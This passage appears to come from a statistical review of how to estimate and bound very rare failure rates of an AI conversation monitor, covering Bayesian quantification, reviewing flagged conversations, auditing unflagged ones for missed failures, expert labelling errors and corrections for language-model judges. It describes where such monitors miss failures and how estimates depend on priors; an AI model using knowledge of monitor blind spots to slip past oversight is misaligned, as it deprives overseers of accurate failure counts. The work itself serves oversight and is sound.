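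In the newer tests, Precise Quantifier again gave the narrowest intervals on antibody data and on the LeQua text benchmarks. It also did so on the reviews, except on two of the three collections when there were 250 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases. The paper concludes that the method's advantage grows with the classifier's accuracy and the ratio of labelled to unlabelled cases. That is discouraging for monitoring, where the ratio is tiny. The monitor has 2,200 labelled conversations and 100,000 unlabelled ones.

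The comparison with flags also depends on the threshold. Igiraneza and colleagues chose BayesianCC's threshold to maximise the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of classification accuracy, on the calibration set. When half of that set is positive, the chosen threshold tends to balance the two kinds of error. A much stricter threshold would usually be better for rare failures, so the test doesn't show how well flags could do.

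### Smooth densities and expectation maximisation

Binning treats all scores in a bin as equal. *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) instead estimates a smooth density for each class. It places a small bell curve, called a *kernel*, at the score of each labelled case and averages the curves within each class. With density *f*₁ for failures and *f*₀ for benign cases, an unlabelled case with score *z* contributes π*f*₁(*z*) + (1 − π)*f*₀(*z*) to the likelihood. Multiplying these terms over all unlabelled cases and then by a prior on π gives the posterior.

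Ordinary kernels work badly near the ends of the range. A bell curve centred on 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.05 has 42% of its area above 1, where no score can fall. Moreo and colleagues therefore transform the scores using log ratios of class probabilities. For two classes, this amounts to using the log odds, which puts 0.99 and 0.9999 far apart even though they differ by less than 0.01.

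A score of exactly 1 has infinite log odds, so Moreo and colleagues move each score *p* slightly towards the centre before the transformation. For two classes, they replace *p* with (1 − λ)*p* + λ/2. With λ = 0.001, a score of 1 becomes 0.9995. Without this adjustment, the method made large errors on a few of their datasets. They choose λ and the width of the kernels by testing them on held-out data.

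*Expectation maximisation* uses the classifier's probabilities directly. It starts with the prevalence in the calibration data, adjusts each case's probability for the current prevalence estimate, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. Each adjustment multiplies the classifier's original odds for a case by the ratio of the current prevalence odds to the calibration prevalence odds. MAPLS is a Bayesian version that adds a prior on prevalence.

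When failures are rare, small differences between high scores change the adjusted probability a lot. If half the calibration cases were failures, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that a case is a failure. At a prevalence of 0.1%, those odds fall to about 1 to 10, or a 9% chance of failure, while a score of 0.9999 gives a 91% chance. Checking whether 0.9999 really means one error in 10,000 on a balanced calibration set would take tens of thousands of labelled cases with scores that high.

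### Tempering the posterior

The density method treats *f*₁ and *f*₀ as known, although it estimates them from a limited number of labelled cases. Its posterior can therefore be too narrow. To adjust it, Moreo and colleagues use a *tempered posterior*, which raises the likelihood to the power 1/*T*:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^(1/*T*)

A temperature *T* of 2 halves the weight of each unlabelled case and widens the interval by a factor of about √2, while a *T* of one half doubles the weight and narrows the interval by the same factor. To choose *T*, Moreo and colleagues build 100 samples with known prevalences from held-out labelled data and pick the value with the lowest average score. The score is the interval's width plus a penalty if the interval misses the true prevalence. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which it misses.

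Tempering is a poor substitute for modelling uncertainty about the calibration set. For the monitor's flags, sampling error in the flag rate accounts for only 2.9% of the variance, so a method that ignored the rest would need a temperature of about 34 to give intervals of the right width. With 100 times as many conversations, it would need a temperature of about 3,300, because the sampling error would shrink while the calibration error stayed the same. A temperature tuned on samples of a few hundred cases therefore can't be safely used on millions.

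Score-based intervals can be too narrow if they ignore calibration error. Tasche simulated 100 labelled and 500 unlabelled cases, with a 20% prevalence and an AUC of 0.96. When he treated the estimated score model as exact, a nominal 90% interval had only 75% coverage. Resampling the labelled cases as well raised coverage to 92% but widened the interval from 7.2 to 12.1 points.

### How much narrower are the intervals?

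Moreo and colleagues compared the Bayesian methods on 42 datasets with 2 to 100 classes. They generated 500 test samples for most datasets, with all combinations of class prevalences equally likely. The table shows the average share of individual class prevalences that fell within their 95% intervals.

| Method | Coverage before tempering | Coverage after tempering |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian adjusted count (BayesianCC) | 92% | 89% |
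| Bayesian expectation maximisation (MAPLS) | 85% | 90% |
| Bayesian kernel densities | 89% | 93% |

The adjusted count probably had the best coverage before tempering because its model includes uncertainty about the error rates. It also gave the widest intervals. Moreo and colleagues measure width as the share of all possible prevalence combinations that the intervals enclose. This share averaged 5.4% for the adjusted count, 3.0% for expectation maximisation and 3.6% for the densities. These averages are hard to interpret because the share is below 0.1% for almost every dataset with many classes.

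Two LeQua benchmarks have only two classes, so the measure is simply the width of the interval in percentage points.

| Method | LeQua 2022 width | Coverage | LeQua 2024 width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian adjusted count | 18.1 | 96% | 16.6 | 98% |
| Bayesian expectation maximisation | 14.5 | 96% | 13.0 | 95% |
| Kernel densities | 14.5 | 97% | 13.2 | 98% |
| Kernel densities, tempered | 10.3 | 91% | 9.4 | 92% |

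Before tempering, the intervals from scores were about 20% narrower than those from flags, with similar coverage. Tempering narrowed the density intervals by a further factor of about √2, as a temperature of one half would, but it also pushed their coverage below 95%, so some of the extra narrowing was overconfidence.

Tasche found a similar reduction in width. In the simulation above, 90% intervals averaged 15.1 points for an adjusted count with a standard threshold and 12.1 points for maximum likelihood on the scores, both with adequate coverage. But when he lowered the prevalence to 5% and used only 50 unlabelled cases, choosing the threshold to minimise the variance worked better than using the scores. Intervals averaged 11.4 points with that threshold, 16.6 with the standard one and 14.0 with the scores. Coverage was also higher with that threshold than with the scores (91% against 85%),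 although its prevalence estimates averaged 3.6% rather than 5%. Tasche ran each simulation just 100 times, so differences of a few percentage points in coverage could be due to chance.

The evidence at prevalences closest to zero comes from antibody tests. *Estimating the cumulative incidence of SARS-CoV-2 with imperfect serological tests* (Bouman, Riou and colleagues, 2021) simulated surveys of 10,000 people in which 1%, 4% or 8% had been infected, with 5,000 known infections and 5,000 uninfected controls for calibration. Using the measured antibody levels gave narrower intervals than a Bayesian model of positive and negative results, especially when infections were rare and the test was inaccurate. In those conditions, the Bayesian model also slightly overestimated the infection rate, probably because of its flat priors.

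This comparison has the same weakness as the others. Bouman and colleagues tried two cutoffs, one that maximised Youden's J and one that fixed the specificity at 99%. At a prevalence of 1%, even the stricter cutoff produces about as many false positives as there are infections. Bouman and colleagues also compared interval widths without reporting coverage.

Scores can reveal some calibration problems that flags hide. Bouman and colleagues simulated a population in which a fifth of infections were asymptomatic and produced lower antibody levels, but the calibration set contained only severe cases. The standard score model underestimated total infections. Adding a third group with an unknown average antibody level removed the bias, and a statistical test can check whether the data support such a group. In their simulation, the antibody levels of severe cases and controls did not overlap. If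 a fifth of the monitor's 59 estimated failures were of an unfamiliar kind, the model would have to find about 12 conversations among 100,000, which it could do only if their scores were very unusual for benign conversations.

### Why these tests say little about a prevalence of 0.1%

Igiraneza and colleagues average their results over prevalences from 0 to 1, and Moreo and colleagues' main tests also cover the whole range evenly. With an even spread, only about one in 1,000 samples would have a prevalence below 0.1%. The two-class LeQua samples contain 250 cases each, so a single positive case makes up 0.4% of a sample. An average interval width of 13 percentage points therefore doesn't show whether a method can distinguish a prevalence of 0.05% from one of 0.1%.

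Moreo and colleagues ran one test with many prevalences close to zero. The Bayesian methods did much better than the bootstrapped ones, and log-odds kernels did better than ordinary kernels. But the Bayesian methods were given a prior that favoured extreme prevalences, which was correct for that test. Moreo and colleagues also reported only the errors of the estimates, not the coverage of the intervals, and they left out the LeQua benchmarks, so every remaining dataset had more than two classes.

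The calibration sets differ just as much from the monitoring problem. A set of 1,000 cases, half of them positive, has plenty of failures but only 500 benign cases. That is enough to estimate the share of benign cases with moderate scores, but too few to show whether one in 10,000 gets a very high score.

### When no benign calibration case scores very high

None of the monitor's 2,000 benign calibration cases scored very high, so the prior largely determines the estimate of how many of the 30 very high scores in deployment are false alarms. A uniform Dirichlet prior adds one imaginary benign case to each bin. One case in about 2,000 corresponds to about 50 in 100,000 conversations, which is more than enough to explain all 30.

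| Assumption about benign scores | Median prevalence | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior over the three bins | 0.036% | 0.07% |
| One-tenth of an imaginary case in each bin | 0.06% | 0.08% |
| Benign conversations never score very high | 0.06% | 0.08% |

The upper bound changes little, because it depends mainly on the small number of very high scores. The lower end changes much more. The probability that the prevalence is below 0.03% is about 40% with the uniform prior and less than 5% with the weaker one. The prior on the false positive rate has the same effect when the model uses only flags.

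Calibration data could replace the prior, but this would take more than 10,000 benign cases. If none of 10,000 scored very high, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 0.03%, which could still explain all 30 conversations.

More bins make the problem worse, because each bin has fewer labelled cases and adds its own imaginary ones. In one of Tasche's simulations, with a weak classifier, 50 unlabelled cases and a prevalence of 5%, nominal 90% intervals from a bootstrapped histogram method had 83% coverage with four bins and 62% with eight. With eight bins, the average estimate was 18%. Bins with equal numbers of cases can also obscure rare failures. If the developers divided the monitor's deployment traffic into eight equal bins, the top one would hold 12,500 conversations, and the 30 with very high scores would make up only 0.24% of them.

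Smooth densities still depend on assumptions. If no benign calibration case has a very high score, the estimated benign density there comes entirely from the tails of kernels centred on lower scores. Three standard deviations from its centre, a Gaussian kernel has 1.1% of its peak height. If the kernel is half as wide, the same point is six standard deviations out, and the height is less than 0.000002% of the peak. The choice of kernel width can therefore decide whether a very high score counts as a likely false alarm or as near-certain proof of a failure, and the resulting interval doesn't account for uncertainty about that choice.

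## Which additional labels narrow the interval most?

The monitor's developers could reduce their uncertainty by running the monitor on more conversations, labeling more benign calibration cases, collecting more known failures, or asking experts to review the conversations it flagged. The table assumes that new data match the existing rates, so that 20,000 benign cases produce 20 false alarms and experts confirm 50 of the 150 flags. The intervals use the normal approximation, with negative limits set to zero.

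| Additional data | New expert labels | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 to 0.224% |
| Unlimited unlabelled conversations | 0 | 0 to 0.222% |
| 2,000 more known failures | At least 2,000 | 0 to 0.224% |
| 18,000 more benign cases | 18,000 | 0 to 0.118% |
| Review of all 150 flags | 150 | 0.042% to 0.076% |

Reviewing the flags takes less than 1% as many labels as reviewing the benign cases and gives a much shorter interval. The joint Bayesian model starts with a lower upper bound, 0.144%, but the options rank in the same order.

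### Calibration cases and unlabelled conversations

More unlabelled conversations and more known failures would barely narrow the interval because 97% of the delta-method variance comes from the false positive rate. More benign calibration cases would reduce that part of the variance, but slowly. Even if the developers knew the false positive rate was exactly 0.1%, the interval would still run from 0.031% to 0.087%. The number of false alarms in 100,000 conversations varies by chance, typically between about 80 and 120, and the developers would not know the actual number.

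If the experts find benign cases by labelling random conversations, they would do better to use those labels to estimate prevalence directly, without the monitor. They should also find about 11 failures among 18,000 random conversations, which gives an interval of about 0.03% to 0.11%.

Studies of survey planning also favour calibration over more unlabelled data. Larremore and colleagues considered a survey in which 75 of 500 people tested positive. Increasing the calibration set from 100 to 200 people shortened the credible interval by 24%. When they divided 1,000 tests between calibration and the survey, for a disease with a suspected prevalence of 15%, the best plans used about a third for calibration, with at least twice as many uninfected controls as infected ones. At lower prevalence, the best plans use an even larger share of uninfected controls.

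Liu (2026), in *Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys*, considered a survey meant to estimate the prevalence of depression to within 2 percentage points, using a questionnaire calibrated on 28 people with depression and 1,017 without. Uncertainty about the questionnaire's error rates alone contributed 2.9 points, so no survey could be large enough to meet the target. A plan that raised the calibration groups to 240 and 4,538 met the target in 53% of simulations, compared with 0.03% when nearly the same budget was spent on a larger survey.

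Liu's rule makes each sample size proportional to the square root of the ratio of its variance contribution to its cost per case. At equal cost per label, the monitor should have about 150 benign calibration cases for every known failure, but it now has only ten per failure. Both planning studies divide effort only among the survey, known cases and known non-cases. They leave out reviewing the positive results, which is usually much cheaper for rare failures.

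### Reviewing the flags

Once experts have read all 150 flagged conversations and confirmed 50, the false positive rate no longer matters. If the monitor catches about 85% of failures, those 50 imply a total of about 59. The remaining uncertainty comes from the monitor's sensitivity and from chance variation in the number of failures. The interval for the underlying failure rate is roughly 0.04% to 0.08%, while the interval for the number of failures in these 100,000 conversations is narrower, from about 53 to 67.

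Expert review of the flags also removes the need to assume that the false positive rate is the same in deployment as in calibration. If every flag were a false positive caused by a rise in that rate, the experts would find no failures among them.

For disease surveys, Cai and colleagues likewise recommend using an independent second test to retest everyone who tests positive. In Santa Clara, retesting the 50 people who tested positive would have avoided the dispute over pooling the negative controls. If both tests had a false positive rate of 0.5% and their errors were independent, the first would wrongly flag about 16 of 3,330 people, and the second would almost certainly clear them all. Independence is essential because an antibody that causes a false positive on one test may also cause one on the other.

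Retesting works by making the whole procedure more specific, which can reduce the number of people a survey needs to test. In *Two-stage lot quality assurance sampling framework for monitoring and evaluation*, a tropical disease survey of five clusters needed about 1,300 people per cluster to decide whether prevalence was above or below 2% with a test of 98% specificity, but only 400 with 99.9%. Improving sensitivity had much less effect.

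If the monitor flagged 15,000 of ten million conversations, the experts could review a random 150 of them instead of all 15,000. If they confirmed 50, the interval would be about 0.045% to 0.073%, slightly narrower than before because the flag rate is now known more precisely. The sample must be random, since reviewing the highest-scoring flags first would make the share of real failures look too high.

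### Failures the monitor missed

These intervals still assume that the monitor catches 85% of failures in ordinary traffic. If it catches only 40%, the same 50 confirmed flags imply 125 failures. Reading more flagged conversations cannot reveal the lower catch rate, because the missed failures are all among the 99,850 conversations that the monitor did not flag.

Suppose experts audit a random 3,000 of the unflagged conversations and find no failures. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged conversations, or about 100, could still be failures. Adding the 50 confirmed failures gives an upper bound of 150, or 0.15% of all conversations. This is close to the joint model's original bound of 0.144%, even though the experts have now read 3,150 conversations, but the new bound no longer depends on the calibration set.

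The unflagged group determines the upper bound because of its size. Each audited conversation represents 33 unflagged conversations, while each reviewed flag represents one flagged conversation. If the monitor missed nine failures, the audit would have about a one in four chance of finding at least one. Finding one would raise the upper bound from 0.15% to about 0.21%.

An audit of this size only rules out a sensitivity below about one third (50/150). Someone who already believes that the monitor catches most failures learns little from it. It is more useful to someone who doesn't trust the calibration set, or who wants to guard against a monitor that misses a whole type of failure.

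*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) studies this design for algorithms that search health records. Clinicians review every patient the algorithm flags and a random sample of the others. If the sample contains no missed cases, the method finds the largest number of missed cases among all unflagged patients that would still give at least a 2.5% chance of a sample with none. For the monitor that number is 120, which puts the lower limit for its sensitivity at 29%. Using 5% instead gives 98 missed cases, almost the same as the rule of three.

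Audits can be imprecise even when failures are fairly common. Tang and colleagues tested their method on 2,503 breast cancer patients, of whom 4.3% had a recurrence within three years. The algorithm's true sensitivity was 63%, but in repeated audits of 125 unflagged patients, the middle 95% of estimates ranged from 45% to 87%. The intervals had good coverage. In simulations, treating the reviewed patients as a representative sample overstated sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average.

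### Separate posteriors for flagged and unflagged conversations

According to *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), statisticians have combined a cheap, fallible classifier with exact labels on a subsample since at least 1970, when Tenenbein worked out how to choose the two sample sizes from their costs. The Bayesian version is simpler than the joint model. Let θ₁ be the share of flagged conversations that are failures and θ₀ the share of unflagged ones. The prevalence is their average, weighted by the sizes of the two groups:

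π = *w*₁θ₁ + *w*₀θ₀

For the monitor, *w*₁ is 0.0015 and *w*₀ is 0.9985. Each share has its own beta posterior:

θ₁ ~ Beta(*a*₁ + 50, *b*₁ + 100)

θ₀ ~ Beta(*a*₀ + 0, *b*₀ + 3,000)

The analyst draws a value from each posterior, combines the values using the weights, and repeats this many times. With uniform priors, the central 95% interval for the prevalence runs from about 0.047% to 0.174%, and the one-sided bound is 0.15%. For future conversations, the flag rate *w*₁ is also uncertain, so the analyst should draw it from its own posterior, though this changes the result only slightly.

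The model does not assume label shift or require a calibration set. Sensitivity is calculated from the model's other parameters as *w*₁θ₁/π. Its posterior median is about 68%, lower than the 85% from calibration, mainly because under the uniform prior, a clean audit is only weak evidence.

That prior again matters a great deal, because the audit found nothing. The table changes only the prior on θ₀.

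| Prior on the unflagged failure rate | Median number of missed failures | 95% upper bound on prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 23 | 0.15% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 8 | 0.11% |
| Beta(0.1, 1) | Less than 1 | 0.07% |

The lower limit hardly depends on this prior, because the 50 confirmed failures determine that limit. Reviewing the flags therefore settles whether the system fails at all, but the estimate of how many failures the monitor missed still depends largely on the prior.

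### How many flagged cases to review

In *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023) studied how to divide a fixed number of labels between the two groups. They wanted to monitor Yahoo Mail's classifiers for categories such as invoices and travel, some of which made up less than 1% of all email. They estimated *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are correct, and *recall*, or sensitivity.

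In one example, 5,000 random emails included only 160 that the classifier had flagged, and the margins of error were 5.3 percentage points for precision and 6.2 for recall. Sampling flagged emails more heavily always narrows the interval for precision. For recall there is an optimum, beyond which too few labels remain for the unflagged group. The best ratio of flagged to unflagged labels is

√(odds that an unflagged case is positive / odds that a flagged case is positive)

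For the mail classifier, this meant sampling flagged emails at about 1.8 times their natural rate. Sampling them at even higher rates widened the interval for recall only slowly, so Shang and colleagues generally recommend oversampling.

For the monitor, the formula means labelling one flagged conversation for every 74 unflagged ones. With 3,150 labels, experts would read only about 42 of the 150 flags. That is the best plan for estimating recall, but not prevalence. To minimise the variance of the prevalence estimate, the number of labels in each group should be proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation within it. This means labelling one flagged conversation for every 13 unflagged ones, so with more than about 2,200 labels, experts should review every flag.

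Shang and colleagues tested their intervals on simulated classifiers that flagged about 1% or 5% of cases. The normal, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals had coverage between 92.7% and 96.2% at a nominal 95%. Unlike the others, the Bayesian intervals were for the precision and recall that a second test of the same size would measure, so they were wider than ordinary credible intervals for the true values.

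These results do not extend to an audit that finds no missed cases. In every simulated setting, the labelled sample contained at least nine missed cases on average, while the monitor's audit would contain about 0.3. The normal formulas and the bootstrap fail after a zero count, as before. The paper's simulation method for Bayesian intervals also fails, because it adds no imaginary cases to the counts, but using a uniform prior for the unflagged group fixes this problem.

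### Sampling the unflagged group by score

If most missed failures score just below the monitor's threshold, auditing unflagged conversations at random wastes most of the experts' time. The experts can instead divide these conversations into score bands, sample the higher bands more heavily, and weight each band's failure rate by the band's size.

Weighting is essential when the sample overrepresents risky passages. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) oversampled such passages from 46,479 translations. The raw rate of major errors in the sample was 6.9%, but the weighted estimate was 2.9%. The 500 riskiest passages had an error rate of 28%, but their 140 errors were only about a tenth of the estimated total. Most errors were in the much larger groups with lower scores.

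*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) simulated a filter that removed toxic comments but missed two-thirds of them, so about 4.1% of the remaining comments were toxic. Dividing the remaining comments into bands with a second classifier, and using a small pilot sample to decide how many to label in each band, reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. A poor second classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the weighted estimate, because people still assign the final labels.

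Tang and colleagues found much smaller gains. Even when missed cases were concentrated in the high-risk bands, sampling by score shortened the intervals by only about 4%. It did not consistently help on the breast cancer data, partly because a pilot sample of 75 patients contained too few missed cases to show where the others were. A pilot sample of that size would be even less informative for the monitor, since 75 random unflagged conversations would almost never include a failure.

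When an audit finds no failures, sampling by score can give a higher upper bound than sampling at random. Suppose 5,000 unflagged conversations have intermediate scores and 94,850 have low ones, and experts review 1,500 from each band and find no failures. The low band alone could contain up to 190 missed failures, almost twice the upper bound from a random audit of 3,000 that also found none. Without further assumptions, sampling every band at the same rate protects best against failures that could be anywhere.

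The bound falls if the analyst also knows how missed failures tend to score. Suppose 24 of the 30 known failures the monitor missed in calibration had intermediate scores, and the analyst assumes that 80% of missed failures in deployment do too. Reviewing 3,000 of the 5,000 intermediate conversations should then catch 48% of all missed failures. If the experts find four, the estimate is about eight missed failures with an upper bound of 16, which lowers the bound on prevalence to about 0.07%.

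Reviewing only the intermediate band brings back the assumption the audit was meant to remove. If failures in ordinary traffic are subtler than the known ones, most of them may have low scores, and reviewers would miss those. A reasonable compromise is to review the intermediate band heavily, keep a random sample of the low band, and report the bounds with and without the 80% assumption. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proposes a similar mixture. It uses separate bands to guard against misleading scores and samples suspicious cases more heavily within each band.

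### When the experts are wrong

All these calculations treat expert labels as correct. A few labeling errors barely affect the estimate from flagged conversations, but the same error rate can make an audit of unflagged ones unreliable. If experts mistakenly call 1% of benign conversations failures, they add one false confirmation among the 100 false alarms. Among 3,000 unflagged conversations they add 30, and since each represents 33 others, the estimate rises by about 1,000 failures. The experts' false positive rate causes the same problem as the monitor's did, because real failures are even rarer among unflagged conversations than in the whole population.

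The solution is again to retest the positives, here by having a second expert reread the 30 apparent failures, which takes little time. If the second expert also misjudges 1% of benign cases, independently of the first, an average of 0.3 false findings remain. That still represents about ten failures, so a third reading is worthwhile. The readers should not know what the others decided.

Failures that the experts overlook are harder to correct, since finding them would mean rereading the whole audit. If experts recognise only 80% of failures, a clean audit of 3,000 allows about 123 missed failures instead of 98. Overlooked failures in the calibration set lower the estimate instead. If two of the 20,000 supposedly benign cases are real failures that the monitor correctly flagged, the apparent false alarms rise from 20 to 22 and the adjusted count falls by a fifth, from 0.059% to 0.047%. Cai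 and colleagues suspected this kind of labelling error in the Santa Clara controls.

A Bayesian model can account for the experts' errors by applying the mixing equation to their labels, but it needs information about their error rates. The Hui-Walter model, discussed earlier as a remedy for missing calibration data, is meant to avoid this requirement by comparing two imperfect tests in populations with different prevalences. It assumes that the tests' errors are independent, which is doubtful here too because an expert and a monitor may both misread the same ambiguous conversations.

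*No Gold Standard Estimation of the Sensitivity and Specificity*, which applies the model to two molecular tests for trypanosome parasites in Kenya, gives each test's specificity a uniform prior from 50% to 100%. That prior would be a poor choice for rare failures because it gives only a 0.2% probability to a false positive rate below 0.1%. Mixing conversations with well-established labels into the experts' queue would measure their error rate more directly. But even if the experts labeled 3,000 benign test conversations without a mistake, the upper bound on their false positive rate would still be 0.1%, about ten times the expected share of real failures among the unflagged conversations being audited.

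## How do evaluations of language models handle failure rates close to zero?

Developers often publish very low rates for their language models as single numbers. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.01% of messages contain signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI gave no intervals, sample sizes or classifier error rates. These figures describe users' distress rather than model failures, but the measurement problem is the same. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in 20,000 harmless messages, false alarms would account for half of a 0.01% rate. Ruling out a false positive rate that high would require testing the classifier on about 60,000 messages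 reliably labeled as harmless and getting no false alarms.

A rate of 0.0%, such as the one in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, means little without a sample size. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1% after no failures in 300 responses and 0.01% after none in 30,000. Rounding can also hide failures. One failure in 2,500 responses is 0.04%, which rounds to 0.0%, but at that rate ten million conversations would contain 4,000 failures. If a language model graded the responses and caught only half of the failures, both upper bounds would double.

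In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed several ways to correct for the errors of language-model judges. Most of their tests used failure rates far above those that developers now publish.

### An interval for the adjusted count

Lee and colleagues use the adjusted count with the Lang-Reiczigel interval discussed earlier, which too often lay above the true value at low prevalence. They add imaginary cases to the data before calculating a delta-method interval. For a 95% interval, they add about two flagged and two unflagged cases to the deployment data. They also add one flagged and one unflagged case to the known failures, and the same to the known benign cases. A small correction then shifts the centre of the interval.

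The imaginary cases keep the interval from collapsing when a count is zero. For the monitor, the interval with imaginary cases runs from zero to 0.204%, compared with upper limits of 0.224% for the Wald interval and 0.144% for the joint Bayesian model. It differs more from the Wald interval if the calibration set contains no false alarms. The Wald interval then shrinks to between 0.146% and 0.207%, while the interval with imaginary cases runs from 0.002% to 0.240%. Most of this difference comes from adding one imaginary false alarm to the benign cases, much as a uniform prior would.

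The method assumes label shift. The simulations that gave close to 95% coverage used 1,000 test cases, 200 calibration labels and true rates in steps of five percentage points, so the lowest rate above zero was 5%. Lee and colleagues also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini to predict the votes and estimated how often each of six models won. Over 100 random splits of the data, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. Their average width ranged from 18 to 27 percentage points, which may be acceptable for a win rate but would be useless for a failure rate of 0.1%.

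The same paper asks when it is worth using a judge at all. Suppose a company can afford a fixed number of human labels on random cases. It can count the failures among them, or use them to calibrate a judge that then grades an unlimited number of other cases. In large samples, the second option has the lower variance only if

π(1 − π) ≥ [(1 − π)*f*(1 − *f*) + π*s*(1 − *s*)] / (*s* − *f*)²

where π is the prevalence, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate. A judge that is right 99% of the time on both classes meets this condition only if the prevalence is above about 1%. The monitor, with its much lower false positive rate, needs a prevalence above about 0.17%, nearly three times its estimate. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

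Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing calibration labels between the two classes. For the monitor, their rule gives about 65 benign cases for every known failure, while Liu's rule, described in the previous section, gives about 150. The results differ mainly because Lee and colleagues use the flag rate as a stand-in for the prevalence, and two-thirds of the monitor's flags are false alarms.

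### Prediction-powered inference

Chen and colleagues compare the adjusted count with several versions of prediction-powered inference. The tuned version, called PPI++, starts from the share of failures in a random labelled sample and corrects it with the judge's flags:

estimate = labelled failure rate + λ × (flag rate in the unlabelled cases − flag rate in the labelled sample)

If the labelled sample contains more flags than usual, it probably also contains more failures than usual, so the correction lowers the estimate. The basic version sets λ to 1, while PPI++ chooses the value that minimises the variance. For yes-or-no labels, Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI++ is as precise as fitting the prevalence and both error rates by maximum likelihood. The adjusted count is less precise because it ignores the share of failures in the calibration set, which is informative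 when that set is a random sample.

The simulations used 2,000 cases, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. Prevalence ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judges had sensitivities and specificities between 60% and 80%. With the worst judge, intervals from the adjusted count were about ten times as long as those from PPI++.

Chen and colleagues also found a large gap in interval width on Chatbot Arena data. They calibrated two judges on 10% of the votes for each of three pairs of models, which was 41 to 49 votes per pair. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points for the adjusted count. The adjusted count's intervals always contained the true value, but only because they covered most of the possible range. These judges were weak, with a Youden's J between 0.14 and 0.46, compared with 0.85 for the monitor. The adjusted count divides by J, so a small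 J greatly magnifies any error, and these results are weak evidence of how the methods would compare with a good classifier.

For rare failures, even PPI++ gains little from the judge. The formulas in the paper imply that its variance, relative to simply counting the labelled failures, is

1 − ρ² × (unlabelled cases / all cases)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. For the monitor, ρ² is only about 0.28. When failures are rare, ρ² is roughly Youden's J multiplied by the share of flags that are correct, and only a third of the monitor's flags are correct. With 2,200 random labels and 100,000 unlabelled conversations, using the monitor would shorten the interval by about 15%.

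Samples with no failures are also a problem for PPI++. At a prevalence of 0.059%, about 27% of random samples of 2,200 conversations contain no failures. The labels in such a sample have no correlation with the flags, so PPI++ sets λ to zero and ignores the monitor. Its prevalence estimate and standard error are then both zero. Chen and colleagues calculate their intervals on the log-odds scale, which isn't possible for an estimate of zero.

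### Testing against a threshold

A developer may only need to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test for this:

1. Estimate the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate from a small set of human labels.
2. Calculate the flag rate that a system exactly at the limit would produce, using the mixing equation.
3. Subtract 1.645 standard errors, allowing for chance variation in both the human-labelled and the judge-labelled data.
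4. Certify the system if its flag rate is below the result.

A system whose failure rate is at or above the limit should be certified no more than 5% of the time. Suppose the monitor's developers want to certify that fewer than 0.1% of conversations contain a failure. A system exactly at that limit would have a flag rate of about 0.185%, with a standard error of about 0.072 percentage points, so the observed flag rate would have to be below 0.067%. The observed rate is unlikely to be that low, because false alarms alone should give a flag rate of 0.1%. With the 150 flags the monitor raised, the lowest limit the system could pass is about 0.20%.

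For the monitor, the test is more cautious than it needs to be. If the monitor's estimated rates are correct and the true prevalence equals the limit, the test would wrongly certify the system about 1% of the time instead of 5%. This happens only when the calibration set contains unusually many false alarms, which lead the test to attribute too many of the deployment flags to benign cases. In an example from Feng and colleagues where errors are more common, a hate-speech classifier was wrong 41% of the time and the limit was 30%. The judge appeared to have a false positive rate of 53% in a calibration sample of 25 cases, and the test wrongly certified the classifier.

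The main simulation used 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, with failure rates from 1% to 50%. The rate of wrong certificates stayed below 5%, even in a separate experiment with a judge that flagged half of all good responses. The test was better than using the human labels alone only when the judge was good, and prediction-powered methods usually certified more of the acceptable systems. A version of the test given the judge's exact error rates did better than all of these methods.

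A failure rate of 1% was an easy case in this simulation because the limit was 25%, but certifying a limit close to zero is much harder. At a failure rate of 1%, 37% of random samples of 100 contain no failures, so they can't be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity. The paper describes its guarantee as valid for finite samples, but the theorem allows an additional error that shrinks only as the numbers of failures and non-failures in the calibration set grow. This error could be large with one or two failures. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may lose precision for rare failures, and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as a possible remedy.

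### Constraints on the judge's errors

Another approach limits the range of the error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) fit the prevalence, sensitivity and false positive rate by maximum likelihood, but restrict each error rate to a 75% credible interval. They calculate these intervals from the human labels with uniform priors.

In tests on toxic comments and on unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, the constraints reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Fitting the statistical model separately for cases where the judge was more or less confident reduced the error by up to about 30%. The largest gains came when there were few human labels. Shen and colleagues did not measure the coverage of intervals for the failure rate.

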